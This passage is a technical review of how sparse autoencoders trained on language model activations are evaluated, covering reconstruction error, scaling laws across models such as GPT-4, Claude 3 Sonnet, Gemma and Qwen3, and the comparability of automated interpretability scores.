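Even on one model, a better reconstruction score may only mean that the SAE was wider or had more active latents. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on four layers of each Gemma 3 model, with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million latents and target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. On the residual stream of the 1-billion-parameter model, wider SAEs and those with more active latents reconstructed better, but automated interpretability scores hardly changed.

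*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker effect. Its suite covers the chat-tuned versions of three small Qwen3 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 made only a limited difference to variance explained, although it did reduce the damage to the model's predictions. The narrow range may be part of the reason, since Google's targets differ by a factor of 15. Massive activations could be another. If most of the variance lies along a direction that is easy to reconstruct, even the sparser SAE will score well, leaving little room for improvement. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but Qwen3-1.7B is one of the two models in which the Qwen Team most often found extremely long activations.

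Gao and colleagues argue that comparing errors across widths is unfair in principle. Researchers train an SAE to get its latents, and reconstruction is only a means to that end. But a wider dictionary makes a low error easier to reach, because the choice of which latents are active can carry more information.

An SAE that picks 32 of 131,072 latents can do so in about 2⁴²⁶ ways, so the choice alone can carry about 426 bits, not counting how active each latent is. With about 16.8 million latents, as in OpenAI's largest dictionary, the choice can carry about 650 bits, or roughly 50% more, at the same L0 of 32. The lookup table described earlier is the extreme case of this advantage.

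A wide SAE's lower error is useful to anyone who wants to put the reconstruction back into the model, but it isn't evidence that the individual latents are better. Lieberum and colleagues point out that a latent in a narrow SAE often seems to split into several specialised ones in a wider SAE. Some of the extra latents may represent common combinations of features that the narrow SAE had already found.

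A similar problem appears when width is held fixed. Naihin and Stambler compared their ordinary SAE with a version whose encoder responds mainly to an activation's direction. Both had 65,536 latents and the same sparsity setting, and their reconstruction scores on the same layer of the same model were almost identical, at 77.0% and 77.1%. But the single best latent for detecting a concept was 67% accurate in the ordinary SAE and 81% accurate in the new one.

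It isn't clear what equal width and sparsity would mean for models of different sizes. *Qwen-Scope* provides SAEs with 16 latents per dimension for each of its dense models (those that use all their weights for every token), so width grows with the model. The number of active latents is 50 or 100 for all of them. Fifty is 2.4% of the 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3-1.7B, but only 1% of the 5,120 in Qwen3.5-27B. One could also keep the width fixed, or let the number of active latents grow with the number of dimensions. Each choice could produce a different ranking, and nobody has shown which is right.

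### Where in the model, and on what text

Gao and colleagues found that normalized error in GPT-2 small rose from layer to layer, then fell over the last two. Damage to the model's predictions grew at every layer, so lower error near the end didn't mean a more useful reconstruction. If Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 follow the same pattern, OpenAI's late layer was harder to reconstruct than Anthropic's middle one, but no one has published layer-by-layer error for either model.

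How reconstruction error varies between sites also depends on the model. In both Gemma Scope suites, FVU was roughly the same for the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs (attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens). Errors in the residual stream did more damage to the model's predictions, though. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because later layers receive all their input through the residual stream, while a single MLP or attention layer contributes only a small part of it. In Qwen3-4B, however, He and colleagues found that their dictionaries explained notably less variance in the middle layers for MLP outputs than for the other two sites. On Qwen3-1.7B, the wider of their two dictionaries did unusually badly on the attention output of one early layer. A score for one site is therefore a poor guide to the score for another.

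Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position. Lieberum and colleagues found that error in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B was close to zero at the start of a passage and rose quickly over the first few tokens. For attention outputs it was essentially flat after about 100 tokens, while in the residual stream it levelled off more gradually. For MLP outputs it peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. Gao and colleagues also found later tokens harder to reconstruct, and suggest that the activations there contain more features.

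The length of the test passages therefore affects the average error. OpenAI used passages of 64 tokens, while Google and He's team used 1,024. A 64-token test of the residual stream covers only the early tokens, which are easier to reconstruct, so it should give a lower error for the same SAE. The size of the effect on GPT-4 is unknown.

Developers usually test an SAE on the same kind of text they trained it on. Google used text similar to Gemma's training data, while He and colleagues tested on a held-out tenth of their sample from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The two suites therefore share no test text, and each has the advantage of being tested on familiar material.

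Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on unfamiliar text from The Pile, a public collection of documents from many sources. The damage to predictions was smallest on formulaic mathematics problems and largest on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspect that the SAEs were trained on too little non-English text. These results concern downstream loss, but reconstruction error very likely varies with the text too.

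Lieberum and colleagues also tested reconstruction on conversations. They had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, and compared SAEs trained on the original model with SAEs trained on the chat version. The SAEs from the original model did almost as well on downstream loss, but the gap in FVU was larger. The researchers suggest that chat training adds new features with little influence on the next word. An SAE that misses these features explains less variance but does little harm to the predictions. The same SAE could therefore score differently on web pages and on conversations, which matters for Claude 3 Sonnet because Anthropic had already turned it into an assistant.

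### Testing "at least 65%"

The 77.0% that Naihin and Stambler report for Qwen3-8B is a good open-model figure to compare with Anthropic's. They also took activations from the residual stream, at layer 18 of 36. Their ordinary SAE uses BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest entries across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others.

| Condition | Claude 3 Sonnet | Qwen3-8B | Comparison |
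|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Residual stream | Residual stream | Matches |
| Depth | Halfway | Halfway | Matches |
| Differences in length between activations | Kept | Kept | Matches |
| Form of the score | Lower limit for three SAEs | Average of three training runs | Differs |
| Width | 1, 4 and 34 million | 65,536 | Differs |
| Active latents per token | Fewer than 300 | 80 | Differs |
| Method of keeping few latents active | ReLU with L1 penalty | BatchTopK | Differs |
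| Number of dimensions | Withheld | 4,096 | Unknown |
| Training tokens | Not given with the figure | 500 million | Unknown |
| Test text and passage length | Not given with the figure | SAEBench procedure | Unknown |
| Treatment of very long activations | Not given with the figure | Unclear from the two scores | Unknown |
| Share of variance in the first component | Not published | Not given with the figure | Unknown |

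Anthropic's dictionaries are 16 to 512 times as wide and may have nearly four times as many active latents, both of which should raise the score. But the L1 penalty should lower it, because it makes the SAE underestimate how active its latents are. Gao and colleagues showed this by keeping a trained SAE's choice of latents and readjusting only their strengths. The error of ReLU SAEs fell noticeably, though not to the level of TopK SAEs. Some of the 35% that may be missing in Claude could therefore come from latents that are correctly active but too weak.

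The unknown conditions could easily outweigh these. Suppose Anthropic's score is exactly 65% and Qwen3-8B differs only in having one extra direction that its SAE rebuilds perfectly. That direction would need to hold 34% of Qwen's variance to raise the score to 77%. Delisle and Tan found that the first component held at least 70% of the variance in the middle layer of every model they tested, though they didn't test Qwen3-8B.

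The problem is even clearer in their own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, which also come from the middle of the residual stream and have 64 active latents. These SAEs explain 99.96% of the variance, which makes Anthropic's 65% look like a failure. Outside the first component, though, they explain only 67.0%, close to Anthropic's lower limit. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which comparison is closer to the truth, because that depends on how much of Claude's variance lies in a direction of this kind. Anthropic could settle the point by publishing that percentage, which wouldn't reveal the model's size.

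## What do scaling laws for autoencoders say about larger models?

A scaling law is an equation that predicts how a score changes as resources grow. Researchers find one by training SAEs of many sizes and fitting a curve to their errors. OpenAI's researchers did this on GPT-4 and related models and found that larger subject models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error. At equal width, an SAE for a large closed model should therefore reconstruct worse than one for a small open model, even if both developers did equally good work. Results on open models are consistent with this. But the curves differ so much between layers and model families that a curve from an open model can't replace measurements on a closed one.

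### Loss against compute, width and sparsity

Most of these curves are power laws. If the error is proportional to *n*^−0.2, where *n* is the number of latents, every doubling of *n* multiplies the error by 0.87. The exponent determines how quickly the error falls.

Gao and colleagues fitted three relationships on GPT-4. One gives the lowest error that a fixed amount of compute can buy, which usually means stopping before the SAE has finished improving. They took this approach from Anthropic's interpretability team, where Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, had applied it to SAEs a few months earlier. Another gives the error at convergence, when further training no longer helps, for each width. The joint law also gives the error at convergence, but lets both the width *n* and the number of active latents *k* vary:

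L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

Here L is the fraction of variance unexplained. For GPT-4 the coefficients are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. With 32 active latents, ln *k* is 3.466 and the formula shrinks to

L(n, 32) = 1.49 × n^−0.163 + 0.199

The first term falls as the dictionary gets wider. The second doesn't depend on width at all, and is known as the irreducible loss.

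| Latents | First term, k = 32 | Total error, k = 32 | Total error, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.419 | 0.336 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.157 | 0.356 | 0.277 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.231 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.199 | 0.177 |

OpenAI rounded the coefficients, which could shift these totals by about 0.01.

With 32 active latents, a dictionary 128 times as wide explains 70% of the variance instead of 58%. Explaining 75% would take about a billion latents, if the law held that far. Activating more latents reduces the error much more efficiently. Going from 32 to 128 active latents in the narrowest dictionary helps as much as making it nearly 19 times as wide. Because γ is negative, width also helps more when more latents are active, with the exponent rising from 0.163 at *k* = 32 to 0.221 at *k* = 128.

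The 0.299 in the table is the error predicted for a fully trained SAE, not the measured error of OpenAI's largest dictionary, which was never fully trained.

### The error that width doesn't remove

At 16.8 million latents and *k* = 32, the irreducible term makes up two-thirds of the predicted error. Gao and colleagues didn't initially expect such a term, but including it made their curves fit much better. They suggest that part of each activation may be unstructured noise that no dictionary can compress well. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which OpenAI's researchers trained SAEs on random noise. The exponent relating error to width was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. Doubling the width would cut the error by 3% on the noise and 16% on the activations. Error that shrinks as slowly as it does on noise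 would look constant over any practical range of widths.

Zaher and colleagues propose a further cause. The activations at a layer may lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An SAE adds up a few directions, so it should be less accurate where the surface bends. To test this, they built 150 artificial surfaces and trained TopK SAEs on points drawn from them. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the SAEs got wider. Curvature explained only 9% of that variation, but 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed completely flat surfaces almost perfectly.

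They also looked for a floor in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Only six layers had SAEs of enough different widths to estimate a floor. Within each model, layers with more curvature and more dimensions had higher floors, as the theory predicts, but this comparison covers only three layers per model.

The "irreducible" error term can't be literally irreducible, because the infinitely wide lookup table described earlier has no error. The term describes what happens at widths that people can train, and its size is estimated by extending a curve beyond the data.

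The share of variance an SAE can explain also depends on how many latents are active. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) fitted a similar law to a middle layer of the open-weight Llama-3.1 8B and estimated that no SAE with 32 active latents could explain more than 76.0% of the variance. A JumpReLU SAE with about 100 active latents explained 76.3% on the same layer.

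### Anthropic's curve for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues instead fitted their training loss, which adds an L1 penalty (with a weight of 5) to the squared error. They call this loss an imperfect proxy for dictionary quality, but found that SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents and do better on other measures.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" varied the autoencoders' width and the number of training steps, and recorded the lowest loss for each amount of compute. The loss fell approximately as a power law. As compute grew, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

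The slope of Anthropic's curve isn't comparable to the slope of OpenAI's, even though both curves are power laws. OpenAI fixes *k*, the number of active latents, so any improvement in its measure has to come from better reconstruction. Anthropic lets the number of active latents change from one SAE to the next, and its measure adds a penalty to the reconstruction error, so it can improve when only the penalty falls. In an invented example, one SAE has a loss of 100 (60 from error and 40 from the penalty) and a wider one has a loss of 90 (60 and 30). The loss improves by 10%, but the reconstruction is no better.

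OpenAI's joint law also describes SAEs at convergence, while Anthropic's curve describes the best use of limited compute. OpenAI's compute curve is closer to Anthropic's, but it measures only error. Because Anthropic left the units off some of its plots, readers can't convert one measure into the other.

### Rare concepts and training data

Anthropic also tested whether its dictionaries had latents for specific concepts, which doesn't involve reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the concept was central to any of the explanations. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

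They then compared whether a concept had its own latent with how often the concept's name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. They used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, that is slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to have a 50% chance of containing one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

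A missing latent doesn't prove that the information is missing. Latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The word counts are rough too, since a search for the element lead also picks up the verb. But unlike the error curves, this rule uses working latents and word frequencies, which mean much the same thing for any model. Researchers could therefore test it on an open-weight model without settling how to normalize the error.

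Wider dictionaries also need more training text. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE has to see each feature a fixed number of times, the amount of text should grow in proportion to the number of features. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth, with the number of tokens to convergence rising roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4 and n^0.6 for GPT-2 small, where n is the number of latents. On GPT-4, 128 times as many latents would need about 23 times as many tokens. If compute per token is proportional to width, training would take about 3,000 times as much compute to reduce error from 0.42 to 0.30.

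Gao and colleagues point out that this pattern has to break eventually, because each latent gets fewer examples to learn from. The two estimates may also measure different things, since an SAE's average error could level off long before the SAE has learned its rarest features.

Koriagin and colleagues separated the number of different activations from the total number of training examples by training SAEs on the same activations repeatedly. With a total of 1.28 billion examples, a dictionary of about 16,000 latents needed 20 million different activations to come within half a percentage point of its best score, while one with 128,000 latents needed 160 million. The number of different activations needed thus grew in proportion to the dictionary's width, which is closer to Anthropic's reasoning.

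Published dictionaries often get less training than these rules call for, which distorts any curve fitted to them. Google trained its Gemma Scope SAEs with up to about 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens, and those with 1 million latents on 16 billion tokens. Using OpenAI's exponent, Zaher and colleagues calculate that the widest SAEs would have needed about 60 billion tokens to be as close to convergence as the narrow ones. The widest SAEs' errors are therefore probably higher than they would be with enough training, which would make width look less useful than it is.

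### What the extra latents are for

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) offers two explanations for the same power law, so a smooth error curve doesn't show what a wider dictionary has learned.

In the simpler one, each feature is either present or absent, and one latent can represent it. The best SAE with *N* latents then covers the *N* most common features. If the *i*-th most common feature has probability proportional to i^−(1+a), the remaining loss falls as N^−a. Each added latent represents a rarer feature, which agrees with what Anthropic saw in Claude.

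The other explanation involves feature manifolds, which are features whose values vary along a curve or surface. For example, a model might arrange the days of the week in a circle. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, the SAEs could keep lowering their loss by using dozens of latents, each covering a short arc. Suppose the loss on such a feature falls as n^−b, where *n* is the number of latents assigned to it. If *b* is smaller than *a*, the SAE minimizes its total loss by assigning most of its latents to common manifolds and leaving rare features out. The total loss still follows a power law, now with exponent *b*. In a simulation with one manifold among many simple features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

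GPT-4's exponent of 0.163 could be either *a* or *b*, so OpenAI's curve can't show whether its wider dictionaries found more features or divided the same ones more finely.

Michaud and colleagues don't settle whether real SAEs have this problem, but they give some reasons to doubt it. When an artificial feature varied in strength as well as position, which they consider more realistic, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. If many latents covered one small manifold, their directions should be nearly identical, but few latents in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had a neighbour that close. In the one SAE where the researchers inspected the closest pairs, each pair included a dead latent.

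Anthropic's frequency rule is further evidence that common manifolds don't absorb most of the new latents as dictionaries grow. If they did, progress in giving rarer concepts their own latents should have lagged behind the growth in dictionary size. It kept pace from about 1 million to 12 million working latents, but the test only covered concepts with one-word names.

As real dictionaries grow, they seem to both capture new information and split existing latents into finer ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) moved latents from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others were finer versions of latents it already had, and replacing the old ones with these let it represent the same information with fewer latents active at once. Templeton and colleagues saw both effects in Claude. A San Francisco latent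 in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, while a group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries had no close counterpart in the smallest.

### Larger subject models

To study the effect of model size, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With *k* fixed at 32, SAEs for larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. The scaling exponent was also worse, so each doubling of the dictionary helped less. They show this in a graph but don't give exponents for the individual models in the main text.

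Fixing *k* may be part of the reason, since 32 latents probably cover less of what a larger model represents at once.

Koriagin and colleagues provide a partial check on open-weight models. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents, 32 of them active, and scaled every activation to length 1, as OpenAI did. The table compares their scores with the GPT-4 prediction from OpenAI's law at the same width and sparsity, assuming the law holds for a dictionary this small.

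| Subject model | Layer | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Near the middle | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Near the middle | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Middle | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Late | 69.7% |
| GPT-4 | Five-sixths through | About 53% (predicted) |

The larger Qwen3 model scores 5.3 percentage points lower than the smaller one, as OpenAI's result would suggest. But the scores for Qwen3-8B and the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B differ by 6.2 points, even though the two models are about the same size. The text used for training and testing matters about as much. On that Llama layer, SAEs explained 66.7% of the variance when trained and tested on mathematical text, and 71.6% when trained and tested on Python code. All of these scores come from single training runs without error bars, and they don't separate out the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found in many models.

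According to OpenAI's law, a GPT-4 dictionary would need about 13 million latents to match the 32,000-latent dictionary on Llama's late layer, roughly 400 times as many. Model size alone doesn't explain this difference. The two teams used different text, and Koriagin and colleagues don't give their passage length or state the baseline for their score. Still, if even a small part of the gap comes from size, comparing dictionaries of equal width puts the closed model at a serious disadvantage. A low score for a frontier model could mean that the dictionary is poor, or that it is good but too narrow for the model.

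*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) appears to show the opposite trend. Of the three ready-made SAEs it compared, the one for Gemma 2 2B reconstructed best and the one for the much smaller Pythia 70M worst. But the share of latents active at once was more than 100 times as high in the Gemma SAE, and the paper attributes the trend to this difference. The comparison isn't evidence about model size, because sparsity wasn't held fixed.

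### Predicting a closed model from open ones

Scaling laws predict reasonably well within a single model. Koriagin and colleagues fitted their law to three narrower dictionaries on Llama-3.1 8B and used it to predict the scores of one with 128,000 latents. The predictions were accurate for the longest training runs but less so for shorter ones, which had left the wide dictionary undertrained.

Koriagin and colleagues found that the law's shape from one Llama layer fitted the other Llama layers and the Qwen3 models to within 0.1 percentage points, but only after they adjusted its level to scores from each of them. For a closed model, only the developer has those scores. The researchers ran these checks at a single width, so the results don't show whether the effect of width carries over to other layers and models.

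Zaher and colleagues come closer to predicting the effect of width. Using 844 SAEs, they estimated a separate exponent for each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The exponents varied a good deal within each model. They related the exponents to the shape of the activations at each layer, including curvature and the number of dimensions. A formula fitted to the 2B model explained 92% to 94% of the variation across the 9B model's layers, almost as much as one fitted to the 9B model itself.

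This formula could be used on a closed model only if the developer measured the shape of the model's activations. It would also have to hold beyond the two Gemma 2 models, which come from one developer. The formula predicts only how fast the error falls with width, so an outsider would still need at least one measured error to predict its size.

Gemma 2 2B's exponent is about twice GPT-4's when both come from an equation with an irreducible term. With that term, Zaher and colleagues found exponents between 0.38 and 0.40 on three layers of Gemma 2 2B, while OpenAI's law gives 0.181 for GPT-4 at *k* = 50, about five-sixths of the way through the model. This fits OpenAI's finding that larger models have worse exponents, although the SAEs also differ in type, training and how the researchers averaged their errors. The same paper reports a closer match when the Gemma equations leave out the term.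 The exponents in both Gemma models then peak at about the same relative depth, within about 0.03 of GPT-4's. Zaher and colleagues call this suggestive, but it isn't direct support for a common law, because GPT-4's exponent still comes from an equation with the term. Leaving it out lowered the exponents on the three Gemma 2 2B layers to between 0.12 and 0.23.

Other coefficients are just as hard to carry over. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted OpenAI's joint law to TopK SAEs with 16,000 to 65,000 latents, after adding terms for using only the first part of a reordered dictionary. The width coefficient β_n was 0.19, compared with −0.017 for GPT-4. The new terms account for some of the effect of width, so the changed sign doesn't mean that wider dictionaries are worse.

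The irreducible terms are the least reliable parts of these fits. At *k* = 32, the term is 0.24 for Llama-3.1 8B in Koriagin and colleagues' fit and 0.20 for GPT-4 in OpenAI's. If both fits are taken at face value, GPT-4 would become easier to reconstruct than Llama at about 4 billion latents, although it is much harder at every width anyone has tried. The Llama estimate comes from dictionaries with at most 128,000 latents, far too few to support a conclusion about billions.

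Google's Gemma Scope 2 would be a better basis for a law that includes model size, because McDougall and colleagues used one method on all five sizes of Gemma 3. A fit across them could show how quickly the necessary autoencoder width grows with model size, and whether it still grows when *k* increases too. Applying the result to a closed frontier model would still mean extrapolating to a different developer's architecture and training data, and probably to a much larger model.

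## Do automated interpretability scores mean the same thing on different models?

An SAE can reconstruct a model's activations closely even if nobody understands its latents. Automated interpretability scores test understanding more directly by measuring how well a judge, usually a language model, can predict a latent's activity from a written explanation.

An automated interpretability score depends on which model writes the explanations, which latents the researchers test and which passages they show the judge. Changing these can affect the score much more than changing the subject model. Scores from different models can therefore be hard to compare, even though, unlike reconstruction error, they don't depend on the magnitude or number of dimensions of the subject model's activations.

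### From an explanation to a score

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* proposed a procedure based on simulation. OpenAI designed it for neurons, the hidden units of a model's MLP layers, but it works the same way for latents. GPT-4 reads some passages along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation. It then simulates the neuron by predicting its activation on every token of a text, given only the explanation and the text. The score measures how closely the predictions follow the real activations, and a perfect match scores 1.

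OpenAI scored automated explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model, and the vast majority scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons, or roughly 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Most of those neurons weren't very interesting.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to make a prediction for every token. Detection takes less. The evaluator mixes passages that activate the latent with passages that don't, and the judge uses the explanation to sort them. If the two kinds are equally common, guessing gets about half right. In a variant, the evaluator highlights words in each passage, sometimes the wrong ones, and the judge decides which highlights are correct.

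Anthropic used a third procedure on Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus, then the company's largest model, a proposed description of a latent and examples of text that activated it. Claude 3 Opus rated each example from 0 to 3 for how well the description fit. A 0 meant the description was irrelevant to the passage. A 1 meant it fit the passage only vaguely, or fit a part far from the activating text. A 2 meant it fit the activating text loosely, or fit the text nearby. A 3 meant it cleanly identified the activating text.

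Gao and colleagues at OpenAI explained SAE latents without a language model. They used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, which produces short token patterns (n-grams), some with wildcards. The program takes a passage that activates the latent and cuts tokens from the front until it finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then replaces each remaining token with padding to test whether that token matters, and substitutes a wildcard if it doesn't. The program also adds padding at the start, in case the latent only responds at a certain position in the text.

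The researchers built each explanation from up to 16 activations and used another 16 to test its recall, the share of the latent's activations that the explanation covers. They also measured precision, the share of places matching the explanation where the latent is active. One latent's explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so the latent was active almost everywhere the explanation matched but also in many places where it didn't. For another latent, both figures were about 0.05.

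### How the choice of passages changes a score

Gao and colleagues describe a neuron from OpenAI's earlier work that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" still gets a high score from the simulation procedure, because the score depends much more on recall than on precision.

For example, in a hypothetical detection test, the judge sees 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 randomly chosen passages that don't. None of the random passages contains the word "stop".

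| The 50 passages that don't activate the latent | Score for "the word *stop*" | Score for "*stop* after *don't* or *can't*" |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 100% | 100% |
| Half random, half other uses of "stop" | 75% | 100% |
| All other uses of "stop", such as "bus stop" | 50% | 100% |

The latent and the explanations are the same in every row, but the wrong explanation gets a perfect score with random passages and does no better than guessing with near misses.

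Ordinary text contains both kinds of passage, in proportions that depend on the source. If one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "can't", the broad explanation has a precision of 10%. For a rare latent that is either on or off, an explanation that covers every activation captures a share of the variance about equal to its precision. A simulation based on the broad explanation would therefore capture all of the variance on the first set of passages in the table, but about 10% on ordinary text. A researcher who counts a latent as explained when more than half of its variance is captured would count this one if they tested it on the first set, but not if they tested it on ordinary text.

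Anthropic's rubric has the same weakness. Templeton and colleagues use it to measure specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present when the latent is active, which OpenAI calls the recall of the explanation. Claude 3 Opus rated only text that activated the latent, so "the word *stop*" would probably have earned a 3 on every example. Anthropic's separate steering tests could expose some wrong descriptions that the rating would miss.

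| Procedure | What the judge does | Does an overly broad explanation lose points? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | Only if the passages include near misses |
| Detection | Sorts passages into activating and non-activating | Only if the passages include near misses |
| Anthropic's rubric | Rates activating text from 0 to 3 | No |
| OpenAI's n-grams | Matches a pattern against text, without a language model | Yes, in a separate precision score |

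Gao and colleagues expect overly broad explanations to become a worse problem as SAEs grow and their latents get more specific. A latent for one borough of London would look well explained by "places in London" unless the test included other boroughs. This unfairly favors wide dictionaries, including those trained on closed models, which are among the widest. Measuring precision would correct for this, but they found it extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they used n-grams instead.

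N-grams distort the comparison in the opposite direction because, as the same researchers say, they can only express very simple patterns. A latent for sarcasm would score badly even if it responded consistently, and large models probably have more latents of this kind. OpenAI found in 2023 that simulation worked poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Scores on a frontier model could therefore be low because the model is more sophisticated, or high because the chosen passages were easy.

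### What else has to match

Scores also depend on the model that writes the explanations. In OpenAI's tests, the average score was higher when a more capable model wrote them, though GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's. Scores also rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. A neuron that scored 0.3 in 2023 might well score 0.6 with a 2026 explainer, even if the neuron is unchanged. Scores from the same year can differ for the same reason if two laboratories each use their own newest model.

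Scores also depend on which latents researchers choose to test. Templeton and colleagues applied the rubric to four latents, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They chose these because they were easy to interpret, and they say the four don't represent the dictionary as a whole. The ratings show that Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries contain some clear latents, but the ratings aren't comparable to an average over a random sample from an open model.

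Even when latents are sampled at random, the mean interpretability score depends on how likely each one is to be drawn. Suppose a dictionary has 9,900 rare latents that score 0.9 and 100 common ones that score 0.4, and the common ones account for half of all activity. Drawing each latent with equal probability gives an average of 0.895. Drawing them in proportion to how often they are active gives 0.65, which is closer to what an auditor would find when reading a transcript. Both averages are correct, so a "mean interpretability score" is ambiguous unless the sampling method is stated.

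Dead latents have no activating text, so none of these procedures can score them, and an average normally covers only live latents. If the live latents in Anthropic's and OpenAI's largest dictionaries both averaged 0.8, the published scores would be equal. But 65% of the latents in Anthropic's dictionary were dead, compared with 7% in OpenAI's, so counting dead latents as zero would lower the scores to 0.28 and 0.74 respectively. Neither method is obviously right, since a dead latent wastes space but doesn't mislead anyone.

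Evaluations also tend to leave out very rare latents. OpenAI's n-gram procedure uses up to 32 activations per latent. Collecting that many from a latent that is active once in ten million tokens would take about 320 million tokens. An evaluator with a smaller sample must either accept fewer examples or skip the latent, and the skipped latents are likely to be the specialised ones that a wider dictionary was meant to add.

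Very common latents cause the opposite problem, because they are trivial to explain. If a latent is active on 90% of tokens, the explanation "any token" has perfect recall and 90% precision. Gao and colleagues saw this in a GPT-2 small SAE with 512 of its 2,048 latents active on each token. Many latents were active so often that the average explanation scored well, even though the SAE did poorly on other measures. Papers therefore need to report L0 and width with the score, or better, the distribution of how often the latents are active.

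Scores also depend on the strength of the activations chosen for testing. A latent may respond to one concept when strongly active and to many unrelated things when weakly active, so testing only its strongest examples would make it look more interpretable than it is. TopK sets many weak activations to zero, and Gao's team found that this made randomly chosen examples more consistent in meaning. At equal width and similar L0, the recall of n-gram explanations was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, and their precision was at least 0.9 times as high. Anthropic used ReLU SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI used TopK SAEs for GPT-4, so part of any difference between their scores could come from the training method.

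Finally, the source of the text matters. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. For example, a latent that seems to respond to apologies in chatbot conversations might turn out to respond to all formal letters when tested on a wider collection of text.

The procedures can also give conflicting results about the same design choice. Google found that automated interpretability scores for its Gemma 3 1B dictionaries hardly changed with width or sparsity. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-2 small, n-gram explanations fit better when the dictionary had more latents in total and fewer active at once. The tests used different subject models and different kinds of explanation, and either could account for the conflict.

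Gao and colleagues tried a measure that avoids several of these problems. They used each latent's n-gram explanation to predict its activity, scaled the predictions to fit the real values, and ran them through the SAE's decoder. They then put the result back into GPT-2 small and measured how well the model predicted text. An overly broad explanation worsens the model's predictions because it activates latents in the wrong places, and common latents count for more than rare ones. The explanations preserved more of the model's ability to predict text than statistics on pairs of adjacent words could, and the results improved with wider and sparser dictionaries. The method can't use explanations more complex than n-grams, and the developer would need to run it on a closed model.

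### Scores from networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that several popular methods, including SAEs, produce plausible explanations for neural networks with random weights, which have never learned anything. It argues that AI research has the same problem as a 2009 neuroscience study of a dead salmon. Researchers put the salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and the standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted the emotion in the photograph. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

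Large dictionaries make chance matches easy to find. If a meaningless latent had one chance in a million of passing some test, a dictionary of 16 million meaningless latents would contain about 16 that passed. That is a reason to distrust hand-picked examples, but chance alone can't explain a high average over a random sample.

The text itself more likely explains the high averages. A transformer with random weights still turns each token into its own vector, and the later layers transform these vectors without erasing the differences between them. An SAE trained on the result can learn a latent for the word "stop", for example, and the judge can very easily predict when it activates. The text may already consist of many overlapping features, which a random network largely preserves. Random layers might also add superposition. In either case, the SAE correctly describes structure that the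 model didn't learn in training.

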